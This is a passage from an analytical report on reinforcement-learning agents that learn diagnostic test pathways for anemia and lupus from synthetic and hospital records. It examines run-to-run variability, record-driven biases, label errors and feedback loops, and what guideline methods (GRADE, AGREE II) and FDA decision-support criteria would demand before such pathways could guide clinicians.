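A reader would want to know whether another agent would have produced the same merged diagram before treating it as medical knowledge. In the hospital study, Muyama and colleagues compared the pathways that different models produced for the same patients. They wrote each pathway as a string with one character per test and counted the edits needed to turn one string into the other (the Levenshtein distance).

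| Pair of models | Average edits per patient | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert-defined tree and agent trained on synthetic patients | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Agent trained on hospital patients and fine-tuned agent | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| Agent trained on synthetic patients and fine-tuned agent | 1.48 | 1.35 |

The fine-tuned agent trained first on synthetic patients and then on hospital records. The distance between it and the agent it started from is the largest of any pair compared.

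Every pathway that differs needs at least one edit, so an average of 0.29 edits means that at least 71 percent of patients had identical pathways under the expert tree and the synthetic agent. In the last row, the average and standard deviation together are possible only if more than half of the patients had different pathways. An average of 1.48 edits is also large for pathways this short, because the agents took about 3.2 steps per patient including the diagnosis, which leaves little more than two tests.

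Edit distance is a rough measure. "MCV, ferritin, CRP" and "MCV, CRP, ferritin" are two edits apart, although an agent that ignores order ends up in the same state either way. If the strings contain only tests, two models could request the same tests in the same order and reach different diagnoses, yet have a distance of zero. *Modified Needleman–Wunsch algorithm for clinical pathway clustering* lists studies that used edit distance, the longest sequence two pathways share, or an alignment method adapted from genetics. These measures can rank the same pairs of pathways differently by similarity.

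The patient on whom the agents disagreed most had sickle cell anemia and very small red cells, with an MCV of 59. The agents' pathways for this patient were on average 3.33 edits apart. The agent trained only on hospital patients made the right diagnosis, while the others answered "inconclusive". One case proves little, but it suggests that a hospital could run several agents and send the patients on whom they differ to a specialist.

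These comparisons are between agents with different training data. Muyama and colleagues also trained each type of agent ten times from different random starting points, but they report the scores and average lengths of those runs, not how similar the pathways were. The pathways seem to have varied, because the average length varied by 2.5 steps across ten runs of a lupus agent, even though accuracy was almost the same (standard deviation 0.4 points). For the lupus diagrams, the team chose the run whose score was closest to the average, but that run could still have unusual pathways.

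A merged diagram should therefore combine many runs and show on each branch the share of runs that contain it. Runs should be compared by the next request they make after the same results, because one early difference can change everything after it. If ten out of ten runs make the same request, the share of all possible runs that would do so could still be as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To be confident that at least 90 percent would, a researcher needs 29 runs in agreement. If each run takes a little over six hours, as training the fine-tuned hospital agent did, 29 runs would take about seven and a half days on one machine, and less on several.

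Requiring every run to agree is too strict when two tests are nearly tied. If half the runs use ferritin and half use CRP, and forcing either choice leaves the accuracy unchanged, the diagram should show the two tests as alternatives. If the choice does affect accuracy, the diagram should omit a branch that appears in only half the runs, because doctors might follow it.

New random starting points are also not enough, since every run learns from the same patients. The researcher should repeat the training with different patients left out each time. This check is as necessary for surrogate trees as for agents, because a slight change in the training data can produce a completely different tree, as Muyama and colleagues note. Even a branch that keeps appearing across these runs may be a shared mistake. Training with the same data and penalties favors stopping after two positive antibody tests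 in every agent, so all 29 could learn the lupus shortcut.

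## How patient records shape the pathways an agent learns

Retraining an agent on the same records can't reveal mistakes that come from those records. A hospital's records depend on which patients go there, which tests its doctors choose to order and what they write down as the diagnosis. All three affect what the agent learns, but none of them is recorded in a pathway.

### Sickle cell anemia at a reference center

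The best result for learned pathways comes from the Paris hospital's patients with sickle cell anemia. The expert-defined tree identified none of them, often because the record lacked the ferritin value the tree required. The fine-tuned agent found 83 percent. These patients' share of the whole dataset suggests that the test group contained about 23 of them. The agent would then have found about 19, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate would be roughly 63 to 93 percent, far above the tree's zero.

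But about one patient in five in this reference center's dataset had sickle cell anemia, so an agent trained there can do well by guessing it when the evidence is thin. Whether the same guess would work elsewhere depends on Bayes' rule. Let $r$ be the pattern "small red cells and no recorded ferritin", and suppose that only sickle cell anemia ($S$) and iron deficiency ($I$) produce it. Then

$$P(S \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(r \mid S)\,P(S) + P(r \mid I)\,P(I)}$$

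In this invented example, 30 percent of sickle cell patients and 10 percent of iron-deficient patients show the pattern at both hospitals:

| Per 10,000 patients | Reference center | General hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have sickle cell anemia | 2,000 | 50 |
| Have iron deficiency | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sickle cell patients with the pattern | 600 | 15 |
| Iron-deficient patients with the pattern | 100 | 200 |
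| Chance that a patient with the pattern has sickle cell anemia | 86% | 7% |

The agent would give patients with this pattern the same diagnosis at both hospitals. That diagnosis would be right for six out of seven of these patients at the first hospital, but only one out of fourteen at the second.

If only the prevalences differ, the diagnosis can be corrected by multiplying the probability of each disease by its new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. This doesn't correct the pathway. Suppose that at the reference center a patient's results make sickle cell anemia 98 percent likely. With the hospital agent's penalties, a test has to add about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy to be worthwhile, but it could add at most 2, so the agent stops. At the general hospital the same results mean a 38 percent chance of sickle cell anemia and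 a 62 percent chance of iron deficiency. Another test would clearly be worthwhile there, but the agent learned to stop after these results at the reference center.

Recording habits can differ too. If doctors at the general hospital measured ferritin so reliably that only 1 percent of iron-deficient patients showed the pattern, the 7 percent in the table would become 43 percent. Correcting for prevalence doesn't fix that, because the difference is in how often patients with each disease have a gap in their records.

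### A missing result in a replayed record

The hospital agent requests values from a stored record rather than ordering blood tests, and sometimes the record doesn't have the value. What the agent learns from such gaps depends on how the program represents them. An item the agent has not requested appears as −1, but none of the three papers on the anemia and lupus agents specifies which number, if any, represents an item that the agent requested but the record lacked.

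The synthetic results indicate that the program must distinguish the two cases. Suppose the agent requests ferritin, finds none, and receives another −1. Its state hasn't changed, so it repeats the request, which ends the episode without a diagnosis. An agent in this position could never discover a gap and then answer "inconclusive". Yet Muyama and colleagues created their inconclusive patients precisely by deleting values, and their agent gave the right answer for 97 percent of the 1,344 in the test group. (Zero would be a bad choice of code, incidentally, because a neutrophil count of exactly zero is what marks "unspecified anemia" in that dataset.)

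The language model system in *TrustMed-RL* avoids the ambiguity, because a request for an unavailable examination returns an explicit status.

An agent that can recognize a missing value can also learn from it, which affects how to interpret the sickle cell result. When a program replays an old record, it can request ferritin and find none recorded. In a clinic, the same request would normally lead to a blood test and a number. The agent therefore diagnosed the six sickle cell patients with missing ferritin in a situation that would seldom arise in live use. The expert tree got stuck because of the same gap in the records, whereas a doctor following it would have ordered the test. The tree might still have reached the wrong diagnosis, because in the synthetic study's version small red cells lead only toward iron deficiency and anemia of chronic disease. The comparison thus mixes a real weakness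 of the tree with a weakness of the records.

Training on synthetic patients also teaches the agent to associate missing values with an inconclusive diagnosis, because the synthetic anemia data defines "inconclusive" as lacking a value for a necessary test. This effect was strong enough that the agent answered "inconclusive" for thirty patients with hemolytic anemia. Their values were close to a cutoff, the agent took the wrong branch, and their records happened to lack a test that mattered only on that branch.

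The agents disagreed most on a sickle cell patient with an MCV of 59. Only the agent trained solely on hospital records diagnosed this patient correctly, and the same lesson may explain why. At that hospital, very small red cells and an incomplete record could still point to sickle cell anemia, whereas in the synthetic data an incomplete record usually meant that the agent should give up. This is a guess from one patient, but it would be easy to check by adding a plausible value for each missing test and running the agents again.

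### Why a test is in the record at all

Doctors order tests because they suspect something, so the presence of a test in a patient's record is informative whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber measured this in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (2018), using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient survived for three years. They could compare the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

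A diagnostic agent could exploit this without anyone intending it. In another invented example, 200 of 1,000 anemic patients have iron deficiency. Doctors order ferritin for 90 percent of those patients and 10 percent of the rest:

| | Ferritin in the record | No ferritin in the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron deficiency | 180 | 20 |
| Another cause | 80 | 720 |

A program that always answers "another cause" is right for 800 patients. One that answers "iron deficiency" whenever a ferritin result exists, regardless of its value, is right for 900. That gain of ten percentage points is more than four times the gain needed to offset the hospital agent's penalty, so requesting ferritin would still be worthwhile if every result had been replaced by the word "done".

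In live use this information disappears, because the agent's own request causes the test. If the agent requested ferritin for all 1,000 patients, every record would contain a result, and the rule that had been right for 900 patients would be right for only 200. A real agent would also use the ferritin value and would do much better. But it would tend to overdiagnose iron deficiency, because 69 percent of the patients with a ferritin result in its training data had the disease, compared with 20 percent of the patients it would now be testing.

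The robustness experiments on synthetic data delete values at random, so a missing value gives no information about the patient. The experiments therefore measure whether an agent can learn from less data, but not whether it has learned the habits of the doctors who ordered the tests.

For lupus, Muyama and colleagues also filled the gaps before training by copying each missing value from the most similar patient. This is reasonable when the gaps are random, but in hospital records the patients with an anti-dsDNA result are mainly those whom a doctor suspected of having lupus. Copying their results to similar patients whom nobody suspected of having it would give too many of those patients a positive result.

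Matsson's thesis includes decision trees and other models that learn to avoid relying on values that are likely to be missing. These models matched the performance of ordinary ones while using very few missing values. A diagnostic pathway built this way would get stuck on missing values less often. It would also follow doctors' existing habits more closely, because it would seldom include tests they seldom ordered.

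A record also makes it unclear what counts as one step. Muyama and colleagues acknowledge in their first paper that laboratories usually run tests as a panel. Hemoglobin and MCV come from the same blood count, so an agent that requests one and then the other makes two decisions where a doctor makes one. In the hospital study, it also receives two penalties. The synthetic records also have no dates, which matter in real records because a normal ferritin measured after a month of iron tablets is a poor guide to the level when the patient arrived.

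### Diagnoses taken from codes and notes

The agent earns its reward by matching the recorded diagnosis. For the hospital patients, the researchers took diagnoses from billing codes and from the text of clinical notes. When they checked the matches found in the notes, precision was 86 percent, so about one match in seven was wrong.

Errors of this size can obscure how good an agent is. If 14 percent of labels were wrong at random, an agent that was right for 90 percent of patients would appear right for only about 77 percent. The hospital agent's measured accuracy was close to 77 percent, but this doesn't establish that it was right for 90 percent of patients, because the 86 percent applies to the matching of notes, not to every label, and most of the patients had no anemia, which is easier to establish. A random forest also matched 86.8 percent of the same labels, so either most of the labels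 were better than the check suggests, or the forest had learned to reproduce their errors.

The second possibility is more worrying. The wrong labels in the lupus experiments were random and, in one setting, made up a fifth of the total. Most labels for patients with identical results would still be right, so an agent with enough data can learn the correct answer from the majority. But errors in real records tend to cluster among similar patients. A doctor may write "iron deficiency?" in the notes of every young woman with anemia before the results arrive. A program that searches for the phrase will then label them all as iron deficient, and more data will make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

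Labels can also depend on the tests that the agent orders, which researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call incorporation bias. For example, a doctor might diagnose iron deficiency because ferritin is low and enter the diagnosis in the record. The agent later earns a reward for requesting ferritin and finding that it is low, so its accuracy measures how well it has learned the doctor's rule. The synthetic data always has this bias because a program calculated every label from the test results.

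Diagnostic errors in patient records matter most for the patients learned pathways are supposed to help. Inflammation raises ferritin, so someone with both an inflammatory disease and iron deficiency can have a normal ferritin level. If a doctor applies the usual cutoff, misses the deficiency and records "anemia of chronic disease", an agent that makes the same mistake gets a reward of +1, while one that recognizes the iron deficiency gets −1. Training on these labels would not teach the agent to do better than the doctor for patients with two diseases. That would require a label from another source, such as whether the patient's hemoglobin rose after iron treatment.

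*Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that clinical records typically contain results and a final diagnosis but no preferred order of tests. The paper proposes a way for language models to learn preferences between tests without examples of ideal sequences, but the records still can't be used to check whether the sequence a model prefers is good.

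### Checking a new pathway against old records

Before using an agent on patients, a hospital could estimate its performance by running it on old records, as the Paris study did. This works better for evaluating choices of tests than choices of treatments. A record shows a patient's outcome only under the treatment they received. But a record that contains MCV, ferritin and CRP results can be used to evaluate any pathway that uses those tests, regardless of the order in which the doctor ran them.

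Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) built on this difference in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*. Their approach assumes that taking a test doesn't change the underlying values and, like Zhou and colleagues' correction, that doctors chose tests based on what is in the record. The first assumption is usually close to true, although repeated blood draws can lower a hospital patient's hemoglobin and a biopsy can cause bleeding. When both hold, researchers can simulate the agent on recorded results and correct statistically for missing ones. This requires less overlap between the agent's choices and the doctors' than methods designed for treatments do.

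An invented group of 100 patients with small red cells shows why the correction is necessary. The agent requests ferritin for all of them, but only half have a result:

| | Patients | Ferritin in the record | Agent then right | Weight of each tested patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal CRP | 50 | 40 | 38 | 1.25 |
| High CRP | 50 | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Counting only the patients with a ferritin result gives an accuracy of 44 out of 50, or 88 percent. But doctors mostly tested the easy cases. Weighting each tested patient to represent the untested ones in the same row gives

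$$\frac{38 \times 1.25 + 6 \times 5}{100} = 77.5\%$$

The corrected figure is less biased and also less certain, since ten patients now carry half the weight. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{312.5} = 32$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. The 50 tested patients provide about as much information as 32 equally weighted ones.

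The loss can be severe for longer pathways. If each test the agent requests has an 80 percent chance of being in the record, independently of the others, 51 percent of patients have all the results for a pathway of three tests. The figure falls to 13 percent for nine tests and to below 1 percent for 21, the length of the most accurate lupus agent's pathways. Panels reduce the loss because results in the same panel are present or absent together.

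Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warned about both problems in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which is mainly about treatment. They urge readers of such studies to ask whether the program had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how large the dataset effectively was, and whether the program would behave as intended with future patients. The Paris study is vulnerable on the first question. Many people with sickle cell disease have known about it since childhood, and a doctor who knows the diagnosis has less reason to order ferritin. If the agent's inputs don't include that knowledge, reweighting the recorded results can't correct for the omission.

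Later work has not solved the problem. In *Dynamic treatment regime for electronic health record*, Luo (2025) tested common reinforcement learning algorithms on four simulated treatment tasks with noise, missing data and differences in how patients respond to drugs, and found their performance inconsistent. Luo also recommends evaluating such programs separately for different groups of patients and comparing them with simple rules and ordinary classifiers. The Paris researchers did compare their agent with simple rules and ordinary classifiers, but their test group was small for evaluating groups of patients separately. It had only one patient with anemia of chronic disease, so the agent's accuracy on that diagnosis could only be 0 or 100 percent.

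Simulating test results, as *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* does, doesn't remove the difficulty. The model that generates the results is trained to make the recorded ones as probable as possible, so it learns what results look like in patients whom doctors chose to test. If the agent orders a kidney biopsy that no doctor would have ordered, the simulated result may be more abnormal than the real one would be. The agent would then overestimate how much biopsies reveal.

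The more a pathway differs from what doctors did, the less evidence old records provide about whether it works. For the same reason, Matsson limited new treatment policies to common treatments. Diagnosis relaxes this constraint somewhat, since the order of tests can differ, but the agent still can't depart far from the doctors' choice of tests. This is an awkward limit for a method meant to improve on current practice for unusual patients.

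### When clinicians start following the pathway

An agent in use also affects the records that its successors learn from. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem with predictions of patients' outcomes. In one example, a model predicts that cancer patients with fast-growing tumors will die soon, so doctors don't give them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond best to radiation, so the patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model continues to look accurate. The paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcomes and was therefore useless for the decision.

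With a diagnostic agent, the feedback loop can run through the recorded diagnosis, even if nothing about the patient changes. For example, the lupus agent's shortcut is to diagnose the disease after two positive antibody tests. About 3,500 patients in the test group would be diagnosed this way, up to 350 of them wrongly. If rheumatologists adopted the shortcut and recorded the diagnoses, the next dataset would contain about 3,500 patients with two positive tests, no further results and a diagnosis of lupus. The wrong diagnoses would then count as evidence for the shortcut.

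A new agent trained on that dataset would have more reason to stop early than the first one. If the shortcut is right for 90 percent of patients, stopping is worth $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$, and further tests could add up to ten percentage points of accuracy. In the new records the shortcut appears to be right every time, so stopping is worth 1 and further tests add no accuracy.

Tests that the agent doesn't request would also become rare. In the earlier example, the agent prefers ferritin to CRP by only a hundredth of a point. If clinicians follow it for a few years, hardly any new patients with small red cells will have a CRP result but no ferritin result. Nobody could then tell from the records whether starting with CRP would have been just as good, or had become the better choice as the hospital's patients changed.

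This feedback loop is weaker in practice. Some of the patients wrongly diagnosed with lupus would fail to respond to treatment or develop signs of another disease, and their doctors would correct the record. Clinicians will also sometimes overrule the agent, and those cases are valuable because they show what happens when its usual pathway isn't followed. They are not a representative sample, though, because doctors have their own reasons for overruling it.

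A hospital could get a fair sample by choosing a small share of patients at random for a full work-up, whatever the agent advises. If it did this for 5 percent of the 3,500 patients with both antibodies, 175 people would have the remaining tests, except for the biopsy, which they would have only if they needed it for other reasons. If the true error rate were 10 percent, about 17 of them would not have lupus. The records would also need to show which diagnoses clinicians made with the agent's advice. Otherwise, the agent's next round of training would use its earlier advice as if it were independent evidence.

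## What a learned pathway would need before it could serve as clinical guidance

Muyama and colleagues write that merged pathways could "suggest enrichments for clinical guidelines". Guideline writers would ask how anyone knows that a new branch is good for patients. They have agreed methods for answering that question, and merging pathways omits most of them.

### How a guideline earns its authority

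In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises on health policy, published standards for guidelines in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. The institute requires a guideline, by definition, to be based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Under the standards, developers should disclose their funding and methods, manage conflicts of interest, and include both patients and specialists on the panel. They should also rate the evidence, word each recommendation precisely, send the draft to outside reviewers and keep the guideline up to date.

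More than a hundred organizations, including the World Health Organization, use a method called GRADE to get from evidence to a recommendation:

1. The panel asks a specific question about a type of patient, the options, and the outcomes that matter to those patients.
2. Reviewers collect all the relevant studies and rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if, for example, the studies are biased, disagree with each other or cover different patients.
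3. The panel weighs benefits against harms and considers patients' values, cost, fairness and practicality.
4. It issues a recommendation that is either strong, meaning that nearly all informed patients would want it, or conditional, meaning that many would reasonably choose otherwise.

AGREE II is a questionnaire for judging the finished guideline. Appraisers score 23 items from 1 to 7 in six areas, and eight of the items concern the rigor of development. The score for each area is

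$$\frac{\text{total given} - \text{lowest possible total}}{\text{highest possible total} - \text{lowest possible total}}$$

AGREE II judges how the developers made and reported the guideline, so a guideline can score well and still give bad advice.

### A recommendation about ferritin

In 2020 the American Gastroenterological Association used GRADE for a guideline on iron deficiency anemia. It recommended that doctors diagnose iron deficiency in anemic patients whose ferritin is below 45 ng/ml, rather than using the older cutoff of 15 ng/ml.

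At 45, the test detects about 85 percent of iron-deficient patients and correctly clears 92 percent of the others. At 15, the figures are 59 and 99 percent. Here is what those rates mean for 1,000 anemic patients, if 200 of them are iron deficient:

| | Cutoff of 45 | Cutoff of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron deficiency found | 170 | 118 |
| Iron deficiency missed | 30 | 82 |
| Wrongly diagnosed with iron deficiency | 64 | 8 |
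| Total errors | 94 | 90 |

The higher cutoff finds 52 more iron-deficient patients but wrongly diagnoses 56 more of the others, so it makes four more errors in total. However, missing an iron deficiency can mean missing a slowly bleeding bowel cancer, while a false diagnosis may lead to an unnecessary endoscopy. The AGA accepted the extra false diagnoses and made a strong recommendation for the higher cutoff, based on high-quality evidence.

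The anemia agent's rewards would favor the other cutoff, 15, because they penalize every mistake equally and that cutoff misclassifies four fewer patients in a thousand. The order reverses once more than about 21 percent of the anemic patients are iron deficient. The agent's choice between these two cutoffs would therefore depend on the hospital's case mix and not on how much a missed cancer harms a patient.

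The designers could improve the rewards, for example by deducting 5 points for a missed iron deficiency and 1 for a false diagnosis of it. Choosing those penalties means deciding how much worse one harm is than the other, which is a guideline panel's job. A panel might therefore be more useful setting the rewards before training than commenting on the diagram afterwards.

The same guideline also shows how GRADE takes patients' values into account. For premenopausal women with iron deficiency anemia, the AGA suggests endoscopy over iron tablets alone, but only conditionally. A young woman whose periods could explain the anemia and who wants to avoid the small risk of endoscopy might reasonably try the tablets first.

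### The same steps for a merged pathway

| | Ferritin recommendation | Merged anemia pathways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which of two cutoffs to use in anemic patients | None set in advance; the diagram shows whatever the agent did |
| Evidence | A systematic review of studies | One dataset, either synthetic or from one hospital |
| Benefit and harm | Missed disease against unnecessary procedures | The same penalty for every wrong diagnosis |
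| Patients' values | Considered by the panel | Absent from the data |
| Responsibility | A named panel | The researchers who trained the agent |
| Strength | Strong, on high-quality evidence | None stated; only the number of patients on each branch |

The last row is the easiest to misread because a wide band in the diagram can look like a strong recommendation. GRADE can produce a strong recommendation for a very rare disease. The lupus agent's widest band would be its two-test shortcut, which no panel should recommend, even weakly.

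The merged pathways would do well in some areas of AGREE II. A diagram with named tests is specific and easy to follow, which counts toward clarity, and the researchers disclose their public funding and declare no competing interests. On rigor, suppose that two appraisers each gave 4 out of 7 for the link between each branch and the data behind it, since the diagram does show support, and the lowest mark for the other seven items. The total would be 22 on a scale from 16 to 112, which converts to a score of about 6 percent.

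The medical guidance used to label the patients gives the pathways less authority than it may appear to. The first anemia tree came from a page in BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors, and a review article in *American Family Physician*. For the hospital study, Muyama and colleagues had one internist refine the tree to fit local practice and the way the hospital encodes its data. A tree refined by one internist may be excellent, but it doesn't meet the Institute of Medicine's definition of a guideline.

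The lupus labels have a different problem because they come from classification criteria, which European and American rheumatology societies published in 2019. Such criteria are meant to help researchers enroll similar patients across studies, not to diagnose individuals. A rheumatologist may diagnose lupus in someone who scores below the criteria's ten-point threshold. An agent that matched every label would therefore have learned to identify patients who qualify for a lupus study, rather than everyone a rheumatologist would diagnose.

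A guideline also has to state which patients it covers. The hospital data came from people admitted to internal medicine or geriatrics, so the pathways may not suit a family doctor's patients. Muyama and colleagues left out one category, anemia from bleeding or recovering bone marrow, because they had too few cases. They also excluded patients whose diagnosis was not on the internist's tree. Pathways learned from these records can therefore offer new routes only to diagnoses already on the tree. This restriction, which the diagram doesn't show, is serious for a method meant to enrich guidelines.

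### Correct diagnoses and healthier patients

Even if all these gaps were filled and the agent's diagnoses were nearly always right, it would still be unclear whether following its pathways made anyone healthier. A test helps a patient only if the result changes the diagnosis, the diagnosis changes the treatment, and the treatment works. For this reason, GRADE treats a test's accuracy as indirect evidence of benefit.

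For a 70-year-old man with iron deficiency anemia, the agent requests hemoglobin, MCV and ferritin, makes the diagnosis, and receives its full reward. His doctor still has to find the cause. It may be a bleeding tumor, so the AGA strongly recommends examining both the upper and lower digestive tract in men with this diagnosis. A doctor who stopped where the pathway stops would treat the anemia with iron and could leave a tumor untreated.

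A short pathway can also miss a second condition. The agent can give only one diagnosis, which for the synthetic anemic man would be vitamin B12 or folate deficiency. If he were real, his low transferrin saturation might mean that he also lacked iron, and treating only the first deficiency could leave him anemic. Missing the second deficiency would not lower the agent's reward, so training does not encourage the agent to look for it.

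Neither study follows patients after the diagnosis. The synthetic patients have no later outcomes, and the hospital dataset contains laboratory results, demographic details and diagnoses from around the time of admission. A researcher could add later hemoglobin levels, transfusions and readmissions to the hospital data to see how patients fared under their doctors' care, but that care was not based on the pathways.

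### Smaller jobs for a pathway

A pathway could be useful to guideline writers without being a guideline. For example, the expert-defined tree found none of the sickle cell patients from the Paris hospital, while the fine-tuned agent found most of them, although about one in five of its sickle cell diagnoses was wrong. Muyama and colleagues concluded that the tree needs revision.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the hospital could have found the problem without the agent by running the tree on its own records and counting how often each disease ended in "inconclusive". The agent's results added evidence that the records contained enough information to do better, at least at a reference center where sickle cell anemia is common.

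A panel would probably not copy the agent's solution, which may amount to guessing the disease from small cells and an incomplete record, but it could look at where the tree fails. On the most common failing route, the patients' average MCV was 71.9, and the tree considers sickle cell anemia only when the cells are larger. Hematologists know that some of these patients have small cells because they have also inherited thalassemia, another disorder of hemoglobin. The panel might therefore propose testing for sickle hemoglobin in some patients with small cells, and it would not need the agent to study whether that works.

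A hospital could also use the agent to audit local practice. It could list the patients whose doctors ordered many more or far fewer tests than the agent did, and ask a senior clinician to read those records. Some would reveal wasteful habits or overlooked tests. In others, the doctor would have had a good reason that the record doesn't contain. Because the agent learned from the same hospital, it may share the bad habits the audit is meant to find. An accepted guideline is a better standard where one exists, so the agent would be most useful for diseases that have none.

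Each of these uses needs less proof than letting the agent advise doctors:

| Use | Checks needed first |
| --- | --- |
| Pointing a panel to patients whom a guideline fails | Specialists review the cases; another hospital looks for the same failure |
| Proposing a new branch | The same checks, then a study of the branch itself |
| Auditing local practice | Clinicians review each flagged case before anyone acts on it |
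| Advising doctors about current patients | Expert review, testing at other hospitals, silent running and a trial |

### From expert review to a trial

An agent that advises doctors would have to pass all four stages in the last row. Expert review comes first because it is inexpensive. Specialists would read every common branch, a sample of rare ones, and the agent's known mistakes. They could reject the two-test lupus diagnosis in minutes. They would be less likely to notice a misplaced cutoff or a plausible but wrong branch, so approval at this stage means only that the agent is worth testing.

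The next stage is to run the agent, unchanged, on records from other hospitals. If a hospital retrains it first, the result describes a new agent. The numbers required can be large. To estimate a sensitivity of about 83 percent to within five points, researchers need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.83 \times 0.17}{0.05^2} \approx 217$$

patients with the disease. In the invented general hospital described earlier, where 50 in 10,000 patients had sickle cell anemia, that would take the records of more than 43,000 patients. Several reference centers could supply the cases more easily, but they would not show how often the agent wrongly diagnoses sickle cell anemia where it is rare.

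In silent running, the agent receives live data but nobody treating the patients sees its advice. This reveals practical faults that don't show up in old records, such as results that arrive late or a laboratory that changes its units. It also reveals where results are missing. If the agent requests ferritin and the doctor hasn't ordered it, the pathway stops. For some blood tests, the laboratory could measure the missing value in the leftover sample if the hospital has approval, but this isn't possible for a kidney biopsy.

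Only a trial can show whether patients benefit. Randomizing clinics would usually be better than randomizing patients, because a doctor who sees the agent's advice for one patient may apply it to a patient in the control group. The main outcome should be something patients care about, such as whether their anemia has resolved after six months. Researchers would also count serious diseases found late and avoidable tests and procedures.

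Such a trial would be much larger than any study of these agents so far. Suppose the share of patients whose anemia has resolved rises from 70 to 75 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, a trial needs about 1,250 patients in each group if it randomizes them individually. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so randomizing clinics requires more. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the number must be multiplied by

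$$1 + (50 - 1) \times 0.02 = 1.98$$

which brings it to about 2,500 per group, or 100 clinics in all. The Paris study tested its agents on 114 patients.

A hospital would also have to decide whether to keep updating the agent after the trial. If it retrains the agent every year, the trial evidence gradually stops applying. The supposed advantage of learned pathways is that they can change faster than guidelines, but evidence that they help patients can't be produced as quickly. A sensible compromise would be to freeze the version that passed the trial and require each new version to repeat at least the testing on records and the silent running.

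### AI in the making of guidelines

Guideline developers have started to set rules for their own use of AI. In 2025 the Guidelines International Network, an association of organizations that produce guidelines, published eight principles, including transparency, advance planning and accountability. The principles cover AI as a tool that developers might use to search for studies, screen them or draft text, while people remain responsible for the recommendations.

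A learned pathway would be a source of the recommendation and not just an aid to writing it, but the same principles would still be a good starting point. A panel that wanted to use such a pathway could say so in its plan before seeing any results, publish how the pathway was made, and treat it as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. Neither of Muyama and colleagues' two studies describes a panel adopting one of their pathways.

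### What the FDA wants a clinician to be able to review

Regulators ask a different question from guideline panels. They want to know whether a product is safe to sell, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first has to decide whether a piece of software is a medical device at all. Its current policy is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but nonbinding guidance document. Software that supports clinicians' decisions escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

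1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The anemia agent probably meets the first two. The FDA counts a single laboratory result as medical information if accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care. Hemoglobin and MCV clearly qualify. If the hospital agent learned to treat a missing ferritin result as evidence of sickle cell anemia, that would be much harder to defend.

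The agent as designed has a problem with the third criterion because it requests one test and then names one disease. The FDA says that software that gives a specific diagnostic output fails this criterion. In practice, it makes an exception when only one option is clinically appropriate, for example when the other diagnoses are "highly improbable". The lupus shortcut may be wrong for up to one patient in ten, so it would be a poor candidate for that exception. The FDA's examples of products that can escape regulation include software that offers a prioritized list of diagnostic tests. An agent that displayed its three highest-valued tests and left the choice to the doctor would fit that description much better, and would also give the doctor more information.

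The fourth criterion comes closest to this report's main question. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether they resemble their own patients. The output should also point out missing or unexpected values. One of the FDA's examples shows how much this demands. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails the fourth criterion for three reasons:

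- The clinician can't tell which information from the record it considered.
- The labelling gives too little detail about the development and validation data, such as how the cases were distributed across sites.
- The clinician has no information about which variables most influenced the recommendation.

A diagnostic pathway with results would fully solve the first problem, since it lists every value the agent received. It would not address the second. It would partly solve the third, because it narrows down the variables that could have mattered but doesn't show which of them did. A list of tests would therefore not satisfy the FDA by itself, though it could be a useful part of a package that also contained the training data's main characteristics, the validation results and a warning about gaps in the patient's record.

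The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic was applied to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to criteria in a practice guideline. A decision tree makes this easy to see. For the neural network, a developer would have to supply cutoffs, or a surrogate rule and its fidelity. The guidance says that some developers may need to test usability, but its recommendations for this criterion don't include testing whether the displayed reasons produced the output. A language model's fluent but unfaithful reasons might therefore look reviewable without letting clinicians check the real basis of the advice, which is the purpose of the rule.

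The FDA's "well-understood and accepted sources" include clinical guidelines, peer-reviewed literature and authoritative consensus documents. A developer whose software implements a guideline can cite that guideline as the basis for the software's advice. A merged pathway can't serve as that basis until the medical community has accepted it, and publication in one journal article doesn't establish acceptance.

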